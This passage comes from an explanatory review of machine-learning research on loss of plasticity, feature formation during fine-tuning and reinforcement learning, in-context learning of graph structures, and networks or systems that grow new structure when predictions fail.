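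### Replacing the least useful units

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a few hidden units with new random ones. To choose them it gives each unit a utility, which *Class-Incremental Learning for Honey Botanical Origin Classification with Hyperspectral Images* (2025) describes as a running average of the unit's activity times the size of its outgoing weights:

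u ← ηu + (1 − η) × |h| × (sum of the sizes of the outgoing weights)

Here h is the unit's current activity, and η, slightly below 1, determines how slowly the average changes. A unit with an activity of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.01 and 0.02 contributes 0.06. One with an activity of only 0.5 but outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.3, so it is the safer of the two. Training then repeats these steps:

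1. Make an ordinary gradient update.
2. Update the utility and the age of every hidden unit.
3. In each layer, consider only the units above a certain age, and select a small fraction of them with the lowest utility.
4. Give the selected units new random incoming weights, and set their outgoing weights to zero.
5. Set their age to zero, which protects them until they have had time to learn.

At a replacement rate of 0.0001 per step, a layer of 1,000 mature units would lose one unit every ten steps. The version in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) also adjusts the constants in the next layer to offset the average contribution of the removed units.

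A replaced unit does no harm at first, because its outgoing weights are zero. It can still learn, because the gradient for an outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's activity. If the unit responds to something that would reduce the error, its outgoing weights start to grow, and its incoming weights then receive corrections too.

This is feature change, because the number of units stays the same. It also adds a random search for new features to gradient descent, which only improves existing ones gradually. However, errors do not trigger replacement, which continues at the same rate whether the network is failing or doing well. A unit is replaced because it is useless, even if it had no part in any mistake.

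*Critical dynamics governs deep learning* misleadingly describes the method as a remedy for catastrophic forgetting. The method spares the units that currently matter most, but it doesn't protect units that matter only for an old task, and ordinary gradient steps can still overwrite everything. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) tries to address both forgetting and loss of plasticity by estimating the usefulness of each weight instead of each unit. It adds noise to the weights that matter little and limits changes to those that matter a lot.

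### Is it better to start again?

Training a new network from scratch restores plasticity completely but requires another full training run. For image networks, it can be hard to outperform. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) reports on an 18-layer residual network that first trained on part of a set of photographs and then continued with the rest added. Continuing was slower and less accurate than starting again, but with "shrink and perturb" it became faster and more accurate. This method, from 2020, multiplies every weight by a number below one and adds a little random noise, which disturbs stuck units but keeps a weakened version of the old features.

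Starting from scratch is much less attractive for a language model. *FIRE* (2026) tested this on a GPT-type model of about 100 million parameters in a second phase of pretraining. A complete reset did worse than continuing with the old weights, even though these had lost some plasticity, presumably because the second phase could not make up for everything the model had learned in the first. A partial reset meant to keep old knowledge worked better.

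Preventing the decline may take less effort than either. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger weight decay during pretraining makes a language model gain more from later training. A model that is worse after pretraining sometimes ends up better after fine-tuning, so a developer who chooses settings by pretraining error alone could pick the less adaptable model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used a standard weight decay of 0.1, and a higher value might have delayed the decline they saw. It is unknown whether existing remedies would prevent the changes in attention heads.

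### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network can also be hard to change because of how it has organised what it has learned. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several unconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. The researchers compare such representations to messy software in which a programmer has copied the same code into many places.

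Their main example is an image of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture is the output of a small network that takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and returns a colour. Users saw 15 pictures, picked the ones they liked, and got mutated offspring. The skull emerged from this process without anyone having set out to make it. Mutations changed the weights and sometimes added units or connections, so the networks started simple and grew.

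Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent to reproduce the colour of every pixel. The two networks' output pictures look identical. Each network's only input is a position in the picture, so the response of each hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture, and these hidden-unit pictures are very different in the two networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and later units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network has a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the two sides match only in the final output.

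They also varied single weights. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull without any recognisable meaning, and almost always broke its symmetry. This can happen when a network draws each side separately, because every change to one side must then be repeated on the other to keep the picture symmetric. If a network instead uses only x² from an early layer on, where x is the horizontal distance from the middle, it computes the same thing at x and −x, and no change to the later weights can make the two sides differ.

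To test whether the trained network contained the same orderly features spread across many units, Kumar and colleagues combined units in other ways and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network's skull image still fell apart, while the evolved network's still changed in sensible ways. They got similar results with two other Picbreeder images and with networks made only of ReLU units.

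The comparison is somewhat unfair to gradient descent, though. The trained network was fitted to every pixel of a single picture, so representing symmetry gave it no advantage. If it had been trained to draw thousands of skulls with open and closed mouths, a shared mechanism might have helped. The Picbreeder network came from a long line of ancestors that people had selected partly for how interesting their variations were. This selection probably matters more than the choice of algorithm. In a 2011 experiment, the same evolutionary method produced much more bloated networks when it had to reproduce given Picbreeder images without human guidance.

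Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data might unify a network's representations. Gradient descent did replace memorised answers with a general method in the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues. For large models, Kumar and colleagues' evidence consists mainly of inconsistent answers. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but nobody knows whether it had formed one method of counting or just covered more cases. A 2025 version of GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Such failures suggest fractured representations but could have other causes, and later models often don't repeat them. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, concludes more mildly that networks often do capture real regularities, but in fragments that are each reliable only locally.

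If large models are fractured, a correction made in one context will often not carry over to others. A model with separate arithmetic for calculus and for physics would have to learn a better method of multiplication twice. This problem would differ from loss of plasticity, since every unit might be active and easy to train. The experiments that changed single weights show which pictures each network can produce after a small change, but they do not measure how fast either network would learn a new picture.

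### Does later training give language models new features?

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes those that earn a reward more likely. Both change the weights, but either might form new features or only change how strongly the model uses features from pretraining.

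Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, applied both methods to the same models with the same mathematical data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for one of them, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Test | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
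| Science (SciQ) | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |

Fine-tuning taught the model nearly as much mathematics as reinforcement learning did, but the model lost most of its performance on common-sense questions, which looks like catastrophic forgetting. Shi and colleagues used a crosscoder to see what had changed inside the model. A crosscoder describes the activity of several models with one shared list of features and shows how strongly each model uses each feature. Most features were common to all the models. Reinforcement learning produced few features that seemed unique to the model it trained, whereas fine-tuning produced many, most of which appeared early in training.

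Shi and colleagues then looked at questions that only the model with reinforcement learning had answered correctly, and found a small set of features (50 or 16, depending on the model) that were more active in it than in the original model. Switching these features off made it fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the model and the test. Turning them up in the original model let it answer 13% to 56% correctly. They conclude that the original model already had the knowledge but did not use it. However, they had picked questions that the model with reinforcement learning always got right and the original always got wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the first model's score and raise the second's. On multiple-choice tests, some of the original model's gain could also come from lucky guesses.

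Crosscoders can also overcount new features. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that many features that seem to exist only in a fine-tuned model are also present in the original. Standard crosscoders are trained with a penalty for each feature they use, so if a feature is weak in the original model and strong in the fine-tuned one, they may leave it out of their description of the original. The feature then looks new, although fine-tuning only strengthened it. Shi and colleagues used a penalty of this kind, so their count of new features after fine-tuning is probably too high. Better tools still find features tied to fine-tuning. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) recovered relevant features in all ten of its test models, each fine-tuned for some narrow behaviour, and confirmed that amplifying them changes what the model does.

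Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked a model with 1.5 billion parameters through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. They used a single dictionary of 12,288 features for the whole run, so that each feature meant the same thing at every stage. Only about ten changed substantially, most of them close to the output. The ones that grew stronger responded to things like line breaks, arithmetic signs and the start of a new step. When the researchers added these features to the original model's activity, without any training, it did about as well as the trained one:

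| Model | Correct, in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from presenting answers so that the grader could find them. This is the clearest case of re-weighting, but the model was small and the run was short. After 2,000 further steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which formatting does not explain. The dictionary also leaves about half of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, so it could have missed a new feature. Du and colleagues designed an artificial task to test whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but they report no result from it.

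### What a model can solve in many attempts

The other main test ignores the inside of the model and asks whether it could already solve a problem before the training, if only rarely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Du and colleagues found 29 school mathematics problems that a model solved on a single attempt only after reinforcement learning, but the original model solved all of them within 64 attempts. In 2025, Yue and colleagues had found more generally that reinforcement learning improves the first attempt but not pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, when k is large. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based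 LLM Reasoning* (2026) contrasts this with training on a stronger model's answers, which does raise pass@k for large k.

A rare success may not count as an ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that small improvements in each step multiply over a long solution. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each right 60% of the time. It will solve the whole problem in 0.6% of attempts, and has a 32% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem in 35% of attempts. In practice this is a new ability, though the model may not have learned any new steps or formed any new features.

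Other experiments start from problems that a model never solves. If the reward depends only on the final answer, every attempt earns the same reward, so the model gets no guidance. Gradient descent has a similar problem with the product of ten inputs, where a partly correct choice of inputs is no better than a wrong one. To provide guidance, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) first rewards partial success and only later requires a complete solution. On some families of problems, models went abruptly from no successes to mastery. They could then handle new combinations of what they had learned, but not problems that required a different kind of solution.

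*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In its controlled tasks, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pretraining had covered a task thinly and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could do. Pretraining covers standard mathematics and programming tests well, which may be why Yue and colleagues saw no gain. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports some evidence for both sides from a trillion-parameter model, whose pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off while its success at the first attempt kept improving.

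Researchers still disagree about how much a model must already be able to do before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on chains of three to five problems in a kind of modular arithmetic, after they had learned to solve single problems. Models that had also seen chains of two during supervised fine-tuning learned to solve the longer chains, but those that had seen only single problems did not improve at all, although they knew every step. Yuan and colleagues had found in 2025 that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, and nobody has yet explained why the two results differ.

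## Can a language model reorganise its representations without changing its weights?

Even with fixed weights, a language model represents the same word differently in different prompts. Its activity vector for "bank", for example, is different after "river" than after "savings". In-context learning, in which a model adapts to information in its prompt, might therefore change how the model represents familiar words without any gradient descent. Most of the evidence comes from one artificial task, and researchers disagree about whether the changes seen in that task help the model or are a side effect.

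### Familiar words on an arbitrary grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. Starting from one word, they repeatedly moved to a random neighbour above, below or beside it, and listed each word they reached. The language model Llama-3.1-8B read the list, which did not mention a grid, and predicted each next word. Its accuracy was the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours. If "car" has the neighbours "apple" and "bird", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, it scores 0.7. In another version, the words formed a ring, and the prompt contained random pairs of neighbours instead of a continuous path.

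To see how the model represented the words, the researchers averaged each word's vectors over its recent occurrences and plotted the averages along their two strongest principal components, the directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid, and the words from the ring formed a ring. An early layer still placed "apple" and "orange" close together, as their meanings suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as in the ring. Other Llama and Gemma models, with one to nine billion parameters, gave similar results.

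### Measuring the match with Dirichlet energy

Pictures of this kind can mislead, so Park and colleagues also calculated the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbours in the graph have similar vectors:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average vector of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The sum counts each pair of neighbours twice, once in each order.

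Suppose the graph is a chain, apple–car–bird, and each vector is a single number:

| | apple | car | bird | Dirichlet energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 × (3² + 2²) = 26 |
| After | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 × (1² + 2²) = 10 |

The three positions are the same in both rows, but "car" has moved between its neighbours. The energy can also fall just because the words are closer together. If we halve all the distances in the first row, it drops from 26 to 6.5, although the words are still in the wrong order. We can exclude this effect by dividing the energy by the same sum over all pairs of words, which is 28 in both rows. The result falls from 0.93 to 0.36 when the order improves, and does not change when the distances shrink. Park and colleagues rescaled the vectors for the same reason and got similar but noisier results.

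As the context grew, the energy fell, and it reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to make predictions. The timing is consistent with this, but the map and the predictions could also be separate effects of the same process.

On a logarithmic scale of context length, accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster. The context length at which it sped up grew with the size of the grid, roughly as a power law. Park and colleagues draw what they call a loose analogy with percolation, in which adding random links to scattered points eventually joins most of them into one network. While the words still form separate clusters, a model can reach zero energy by placing all the words in each cluster at a single point, with a different point for each cluster, which reveals nothing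 about the grid's layout. But the words visited in one random walk are always connected, so separate clusters could exist only if the model fails to register many of the steps.

### The days of the week in a new order

The days of the week, unlike "apple" and "math", have a usual order that a prompt can contradict, and language models tend to represent them in a circle. Park and colleagues put the days on a ring in a shuffled order and gave the model pairs of neighbours from it. The model's predictions followed the usual order at first, but soon stopped doing so and gradually came to follow the new order as the model saw more examples.

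Inside the model, however, the usual circle still occupied the two strongest principal components. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth, and the Dirichlet energy for the new ring fell only in those two. The model's predictions had switched, but it had added a new representation without replacing the old one. *Structured In-Context Task Representations*, an earlier version of this work, also describes the new structure as forming in dimensions that the old meaning does not use. Similarly, in the latent-cause account of fear extinction, the old link survives alongside a new one.

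A map also formed when the words were unrelated, so the change did not require a conflict with the usual order of the days. The days-of-the-week result therefore shows that a model can adapt when an expectation fails, but not that the failure causes the reorganisation.

### Is the map a by-product of copying?

There is a much simpler way to do the task. Every step of the walk leads to a neighbour, so any word that followed "apple" earlier is a correct answer the next time "apple" appears. Park and colleagues considered this possibility. After l random draws from n words, the chance that a particular word has already appeared is

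1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

In 100 random draws from 50 words, a given word has an 87% chance of appearing at least once. The model's accuracy did not follow the curve of this probability as draws increase, or the similar curve for at least two appearances, and on hexagonal grids it was generally lower than both. That rules out perfect copying after one or two exposures. But a model that copies unreliably at first, and better after many exposures, would also fall below the curves.

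Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that copying explains both the accuracy and the map. Induction heads rely on previous-token heads, which record the preceding word in each word's vector. In a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour, so a word's average vector comes to include an average of its neighbours.

The chain apple–car–bird shows why this produces a map. Suppose the words start with vectors a, c and b, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, so that the squared distance between any two is 2. Adding the average of each word's neighbours gives

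apple: a + c

car: c + (a + b)/2

bird: b + c

"Car" is now exactly halfway between "apple" and "bird". Its squared distance from each is 0.5, while "apple" and "bird" are as far apart as before. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and one round of mixing produced a clear grid.

Arditi also reproduced the original result in Llama-3.1-8B, then switched off some of its 1,024 attention heads:

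| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the model's activity |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | Still visible |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

Switching off 32 other heads chosen at random lowered accuracy only to about 0.85. Switching off the induction heads gave the most informative result, because accuracy collapsed while the grid remained. The grid alone is therefore not enough for good predictions.

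Arditi acknowledges that the explanation is incomplete. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only much later. Averaging cannot explain this delay, because the averages always come from a fixed number of recent words. Real attention heads also transform the vectors they pass on, instead of just adding them.

Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tried to reconcile the two accounts by removing the three directions of activity that contained most of the map. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas removing three random directions had no effect. Switching off the 32 strongest copying heads left 28%, and doing both left 20%, close to the 18.8% that a model would score by spreading its probability evenly over all 16 words. Ransome concludes that the map is part of how the copying heads do their work. (The post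 wrongly reports that the grid disappeared when Arditi switched off the induction heads.)

Park and colleagues had found something similar. When they shifted the current word's vector to another word's position along the first two principal components, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time on the grid, compared with 17% without the shift. On the ring, the shift raised the rate from 20% to 61%.

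These interventions show that the directions matter, but not that the model uses them as a map. If previous-token heads create the grid, the same directions probably carry the information about the preceding word that induction heads need to copy text, so removing them would damage copying as well.

### Predictions that copying cannot explain

A better test is whether a model can predict steps that were absent from its prompt. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-27B walks over a hidden grid in which each position stood for four related words, such as four animals. Each visit to a position produced one of its words at random. The researchers kept some steps between words at neighbouring positions out of the prompt. The model still favoured these unseen steps over steps between positions that were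 not neighbours, though less strongly than it favoured steps that had appeared in the prompt.

Copying by category could explain this, although copying exact word pairs can't. If household objects have often followed animals in the walk, a model that can identify animal words can predict a household object after an animal without representing the layout of the whole grid.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks over a grid with walks over a ring, using the same 16 words for both. When the two kinds of walk were equally common, both structures were visible in Llama-3.1-8B's representations, in directions at right angles. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would have blended the structures into one. But copying that adds a word's neighbours from both graphs to its vector could leave both visible.

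They also took the model's activity at the last word of a grid prompt and inserted it into a ring prompt that ended with the same word. At layer 30 of 32, this transferred about 99% of the preference for grid neighbours, including neighbours that had never appeared next to that word in the ring prompt. But after 1,400 tokens the grid prompt had very probably shown those neighbours, so the inserted activity may have contained an answer copied from that prompt. Their measure of Dirichlet energy also rose slightly as the context grew, from 0.785 to 0.828, when it should have fallen. They conclude that the model uses copying and a representation of the graph in parallel, which is possible but not yet well supported.

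For the simple grid, copying probably accounts for most of the accuracy and much of the map. Other tasks need more than copying. When a word has had two different successors, a basic induction head cannot choose between them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that learn to pick the successor that fits the wider context. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* reports that, across several tasks, models' predictions depend on a structured set of directions in their middle and late layers.

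### Using the map for another task

A model that has really changed its representational frame should be able to use the new representation for tasks other than continuing the walk. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this with three Gemma 3 models (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (13 billion). They arranged 16 or 25 words on grids and lines, and confirmed that the models' vectors generally came to match these arrangements. They call a representation "inert" if a model encodes it but does not use it in responding.

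The models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when it began their own reply. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message with an instruction to predict the next word, although their internal maps were just as good. We would expect this if the models were copying, because only a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer, but they meant that the current token was no longer a word from the walk.

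In a harder task, the models read a walk and then several pairs of words that followed a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two rows below it. They then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, they were right about 40% of the time, whether the rule was one row down or two.

Guessing explains much of that score. For the one-row rule, choosing at random among the neighbours seen in the walk gives 33%. Lepori and colleagues give no such baseline for the two-row rule, but we can calculate one. The six examples in the prompt took their inputs from the top two rows and their answers from the bottom two, so they used 12 different words out of 16, and the question used a 13th. A model that chose at random among the other three would be right a third of the time.

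Some models got over 75% on the same grid when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues also found that the words' vectors matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk, so the map was already partly lost when the models had to use it. Longer walks did not help, and neither did showing the models solved versions of the whole task.

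The researchers gave the same task to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Some did much better than the smaller models on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. All except Gemini 2.5 Flash continued grid walks well, so continuing a walk is again a poor guide to whether a model can use the layout. The two Gemini models scored almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often recognised a grid of the right size, but they could do this without placing any word correctly. Hints about the grid and the rule improved the models' scores, but not to perfect accuracy.

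GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 date from 2025, and there appear to be no published results on this task for the leading models of late 2026. Recent work still uses the simpler test of continuing a walk. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), for instance, applies it to research models of three sizes. The collapse on grids may therefore be weak evidence about current systems, especially since written reasoning could in principle handle the difficult step.

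### The same examples in a prompt and in training

In-context learning and fine-tuning can produce similar answers from very different representations. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B the same labelled examples either in a prompt or as training data. Each example was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, labelled "Baz" or "Rud" depending on which side of a straight line it fell. With up to 200 examples per label, the model learned at similar speeds under both methods and reached similar accuracy on new pairs.

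After fine-tuning, the vectors for all the pairs formed two opposite clusters by the middle layers, one for each label. When the examples were in the prompt instead, different pairs kept distinct vectors throughout the network. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast. Fine-tuning had made the two labels very easy to tell apart but suppressed other distinctions. Confavreux and colleagues expect this to hinder later learning, though they did not test it. Restricting fine-tuning to a small set of weight changes reduced the clustering but did not eliminate it.

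In-context learning relied more on tendencies from pretraining. It worked best when the line was horizontal, vertical or at 45 degrees (where the label depends only on which number is larger). When the line was at 30 or 60 degrees, the model's answers shifted towards those for a 45-degree line. If the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the model continued the pattern regardless of the numbers, even for pairs whose correct label was in the prompt.

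The model also learned, more slowly, a version of the task that combined two lines by XOR, which requires nonlinear features. It may have learned these features during pretraining, in which case the prompt only determined which ones it used.

### What disappears with the prompt

In a new conversation, the model goes back to its usual representations of "apple" and of the days of the week. For reasons like this, some researchers hesitate to call the process learning. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that solving a task from a prompt is not always learning it, because the model does not explicitly encode what it has observed. Other software can save the prompt, or notes about it, and supply them again later, but the model then has to rebuild the representation from the text. Prompts also have a maximum length, and larger grids needed more context before accuracy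 rose, so a big enough structure might not fit.

A prompt is also limited to the operations that training has built into the weights. A model without induction heads, for example, would have no obvious way to copy from the walk. But training can supply more than copying. Todd and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained transformers on symbols whose meanings changed from one problem to the next. Among other things, the models learned to recognise which symbol was acting as the identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged, as zero does in addition. The difficulty that Lepori and colleagues found may therefore come more from how their models were trained than from a limit on what fixed weights can do.

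In-context learning causes neither catastrophic forgetting nor loss of plasticity, because the weights stay the same. For the same reason, what the model learns in one conversation doesn't carry over to the next. After a thousand conversations about the shuffled week, it would still need as many examples to learn the new order as it did in the first.

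## Can a system be built to replace its own model when predictions fail?

A language model doesn't retain a shuffled order of the days of the week after the conversation ends, but engineers can add software that stores what the model learns. They can also write procedures that add parts to a network when its errors stop falling. Several such designs work. They differ in what triggers a change and in how fully their designers specified the possible new models in advance.

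### From a failed prediction to a new model

To replace its model, a system must detect that its errors are systematic, determine that re-weighting will not remove them, propose a new structure, test it, and keep whatever still works.

When the model without hidden units is fitted to x₁x₂, its errors average zero, so the system can't detect the failure from the average. But whenever both inputs are +1, the prediction is too low by exactly 1, which noise would not produce. Refitting a, b and c doesn't remove these errors. Choosing a replacement is harder than detecting the failure, because a memorised list of the four answers removes the errors as well as the product does. Adding a third input with no effect on the target would distinguish them. There are then eight input patterns, and if the system has seen only five, the product still predicts the other three, but the list doesn't cover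 them. If the target later changes to x₁x₂ + x₁, the system should keep its product feature and adjust only the weight on x₁.

In a complex system it is much harder to tell whether re-weighting will be enough. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, calls any mismatch between prediction and observation an anomaly. If anomalies persist and no adjustment within the current class of models can account for them, they reveal an "epistemic gap", and the model needs new structure. But the survey also notes that several parts of a model could often be responsible for the same failure, as in the small network that could revise either its expectation or its encoding of the images. *Bootstrap Theory of Representational Emergence (TBER)* (Raynal, Slangen and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates faults that refinement can fix from those that need a new representation,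 but it offers no algorithm or experiment.

### Predictors, simulators and evolvers

A world model is a system's internal model of how its environment behaves and responds to actions. Chu and colleagues distinguish three levels of ability:

- A predictor forecasts one step ahead, such as where a robot's arm will be after the next command.
- A simulator chains such forecasts together. They have to stay usable over many steps, change sensibly when the planned actions change, and respect the laws of the domain, so that objects do not pass through each other.
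- An evolver revises its own model when predictions fail against new evidence.

The survey gives two sets of conditions for the evolver. The first requires a system to trace failures to their causes using evidence it can replay, store each fix in a lasting and reusable form, and check the fix against earlier tests before adopting it. The second requires it to design and run experiments that challenge its model, then revise the model in response. A program that repairs itself from users' error reports could meet the first set without running any experiments, while a robot that experiments freely but never checks its revisions could meet only the second.

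Chu and colleagues list 22 systems at this level and mark whether each one designs experiments, executes them, observes the results and "reflects", which is the step that revises the model:

| Field | All four steps | No "reflect" step |
|---|---|---|
| Physical world | A robot that relearns its own body after damage | AdaptSim (simulators for robots) |
| Software | CodeIt (learns from its own attempts at writing programs) | FunSearch and AlphaEvolve (program search), SWE-agent (software repair), AUI (website design) |
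| Society | Rules evolved for simulated societies | AgentSociety (social simulation) |
| Science | Robot Scientist Adam and a successor (yeast biology), CAMEO and A-Lab (materials), a multi-site laboratory for laser materials, BacterAI (microbes), CASCADE (chemistry), BioLab and OriGene (biomedicine), Co-Scientist, both versions of the AI Scientist | Biomni (biomedicine) |

The survey defines an evolver as a system with the entire loop, so seven of the 22 only partly qualify. Some of the other classifications are generous. For example, it credits the second AI Scientist with reflecting, although Chu and colleagues say its revisions improve the paper it is writing rather than its understanding of a mechanism.

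A system can complete the full loop without changing its representational frame, because revision can mean updating parameters as well as adding modules or expanding the set of hypotheses. CAMEO predicts which phase a candidate material will form, makes it, measures it with X-rays, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks the most informative next experiment. As described, it only re-weights its existing hypotheses. The damaged robot detects that its body no longer moves as its model predicts and retrains the model until it can walk again. The failure clearly causes this revision, but the model's architecture need not change.

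### Networks that add a unit when learning stalls

Cascade-correlation, which Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere published in 1990, lets failure change a network's structure. It starts without hidden units and repeats these steps:

1. Train the weights to the output until the error stops falling.
2. If the error is still too large, train several candidate units, separately from the network, so that their activity rises and falls with the remaining error.
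3. Install the best candidate and freeze its incoming weights.
4. Retrain the weights to the output.

For the product x₁x₂, training stalls at once, with errors of +1, −1, −1 and +1 on the four patterns. Suppose one candidate computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), so its activities are 2, 0, 0 and 0. To score it, subtract the average activity, 0.5, multiply each result by the error on that pattern, and add up:

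1.5 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1) + (−0.5) × (−1) + (−0.5) × 1 = 2

A candidate that computes max(0, x₁) has activities of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and scores zero, so the network installs the other candidate. Retraining the output weights then gives 2h − x₁ − x₂ − 1, which is exactly the product.

Each new unit receives the original inputs and the outputs of all earlier hidden units, so the network can build new features from earlier ones. Fahlman and Lebiere tested the method by training networks to tell apart two interlocking spirals of points. It succeeded in all 100 runs, using about 15 hidden units on average.

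Here the network does change its structure when its predictions fail, and freezing the old features protects them. But the same trigger fires whether the network lacks structure or the data is noisy. If a tenth of the training labels are wrong, the error also levels off above zero, and the network will add units to fit the wrong labels unless its designer stops it, for example by checking its accuracy on separate data. The network can also fail to find a useful unit to add. If the target is the product of ten inputs out of 1,000, a partly correct candidate scores no better than a useless one.

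*In Defense of the Neo-Piagetian Approach* (Licato and Bringsjord, 2011) cites a distinction between static networks, which change quantitatively, and "constructive" ones such as these, which change qualitatively. The distinction fairly describes how growth changes what a network can compute. But the designer chose the type of unit, the wiring and the rule for growth, so on Fodor's view the network has only searched a larger fixed space.

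### Programs that build their own vocabulary

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, learns to write programs. It searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, guided by a neural network that suggests which components to try. It then looks for fragments its solutions share and adds the most useful ones to its library as new primitives. After that, it trains the network on its solutions and on random programs written with the new library, and repeats the process.

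DreamCoder adds a primitive if doing so reduces the combined length of its library and solutions. As a simplified example, suppose a fragment of eight symbols appears in n solutions. Writing it out each time takes 8n symbols, while naming it takes 8 + n, eight for the definition and one for each use. Naming it therefore lengthens the total if the fragment occurs once (from 8 symbols to 9) but shortens it if the fragment occurs twice (from 16 to 10).

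On tasks with lists of numbers, DreamCoder learned a function that filters a list, used it to define one that finds the maximum, and used that to define a third that finds the nth largest element. It could then sort a list by finding each of these elements in turn. The sorting program needs five function calls when written with the learned functions and 32 with only the original ones, which would have made it far too long for a blind search to find.

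DreamCoder creates new primitives by naming fragments of programs that have solved tasks. An unsolved task provides no program, so it has no fragments to name. DreamCoder is therefore more like the children Karmiloff-Smith described, who reorganise a skill after mastering it, than like a learner whose expectations have failed. Its main contribution is a way of proposing new structure from what already works.

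Like the name LIFT, the new library adds no expressive power, but it changes the frame in the sense that matters for learning, because it changes which programs are short enough to find. The designers fixed the original language and the preference for short descriptions in advance.

### World models written as code

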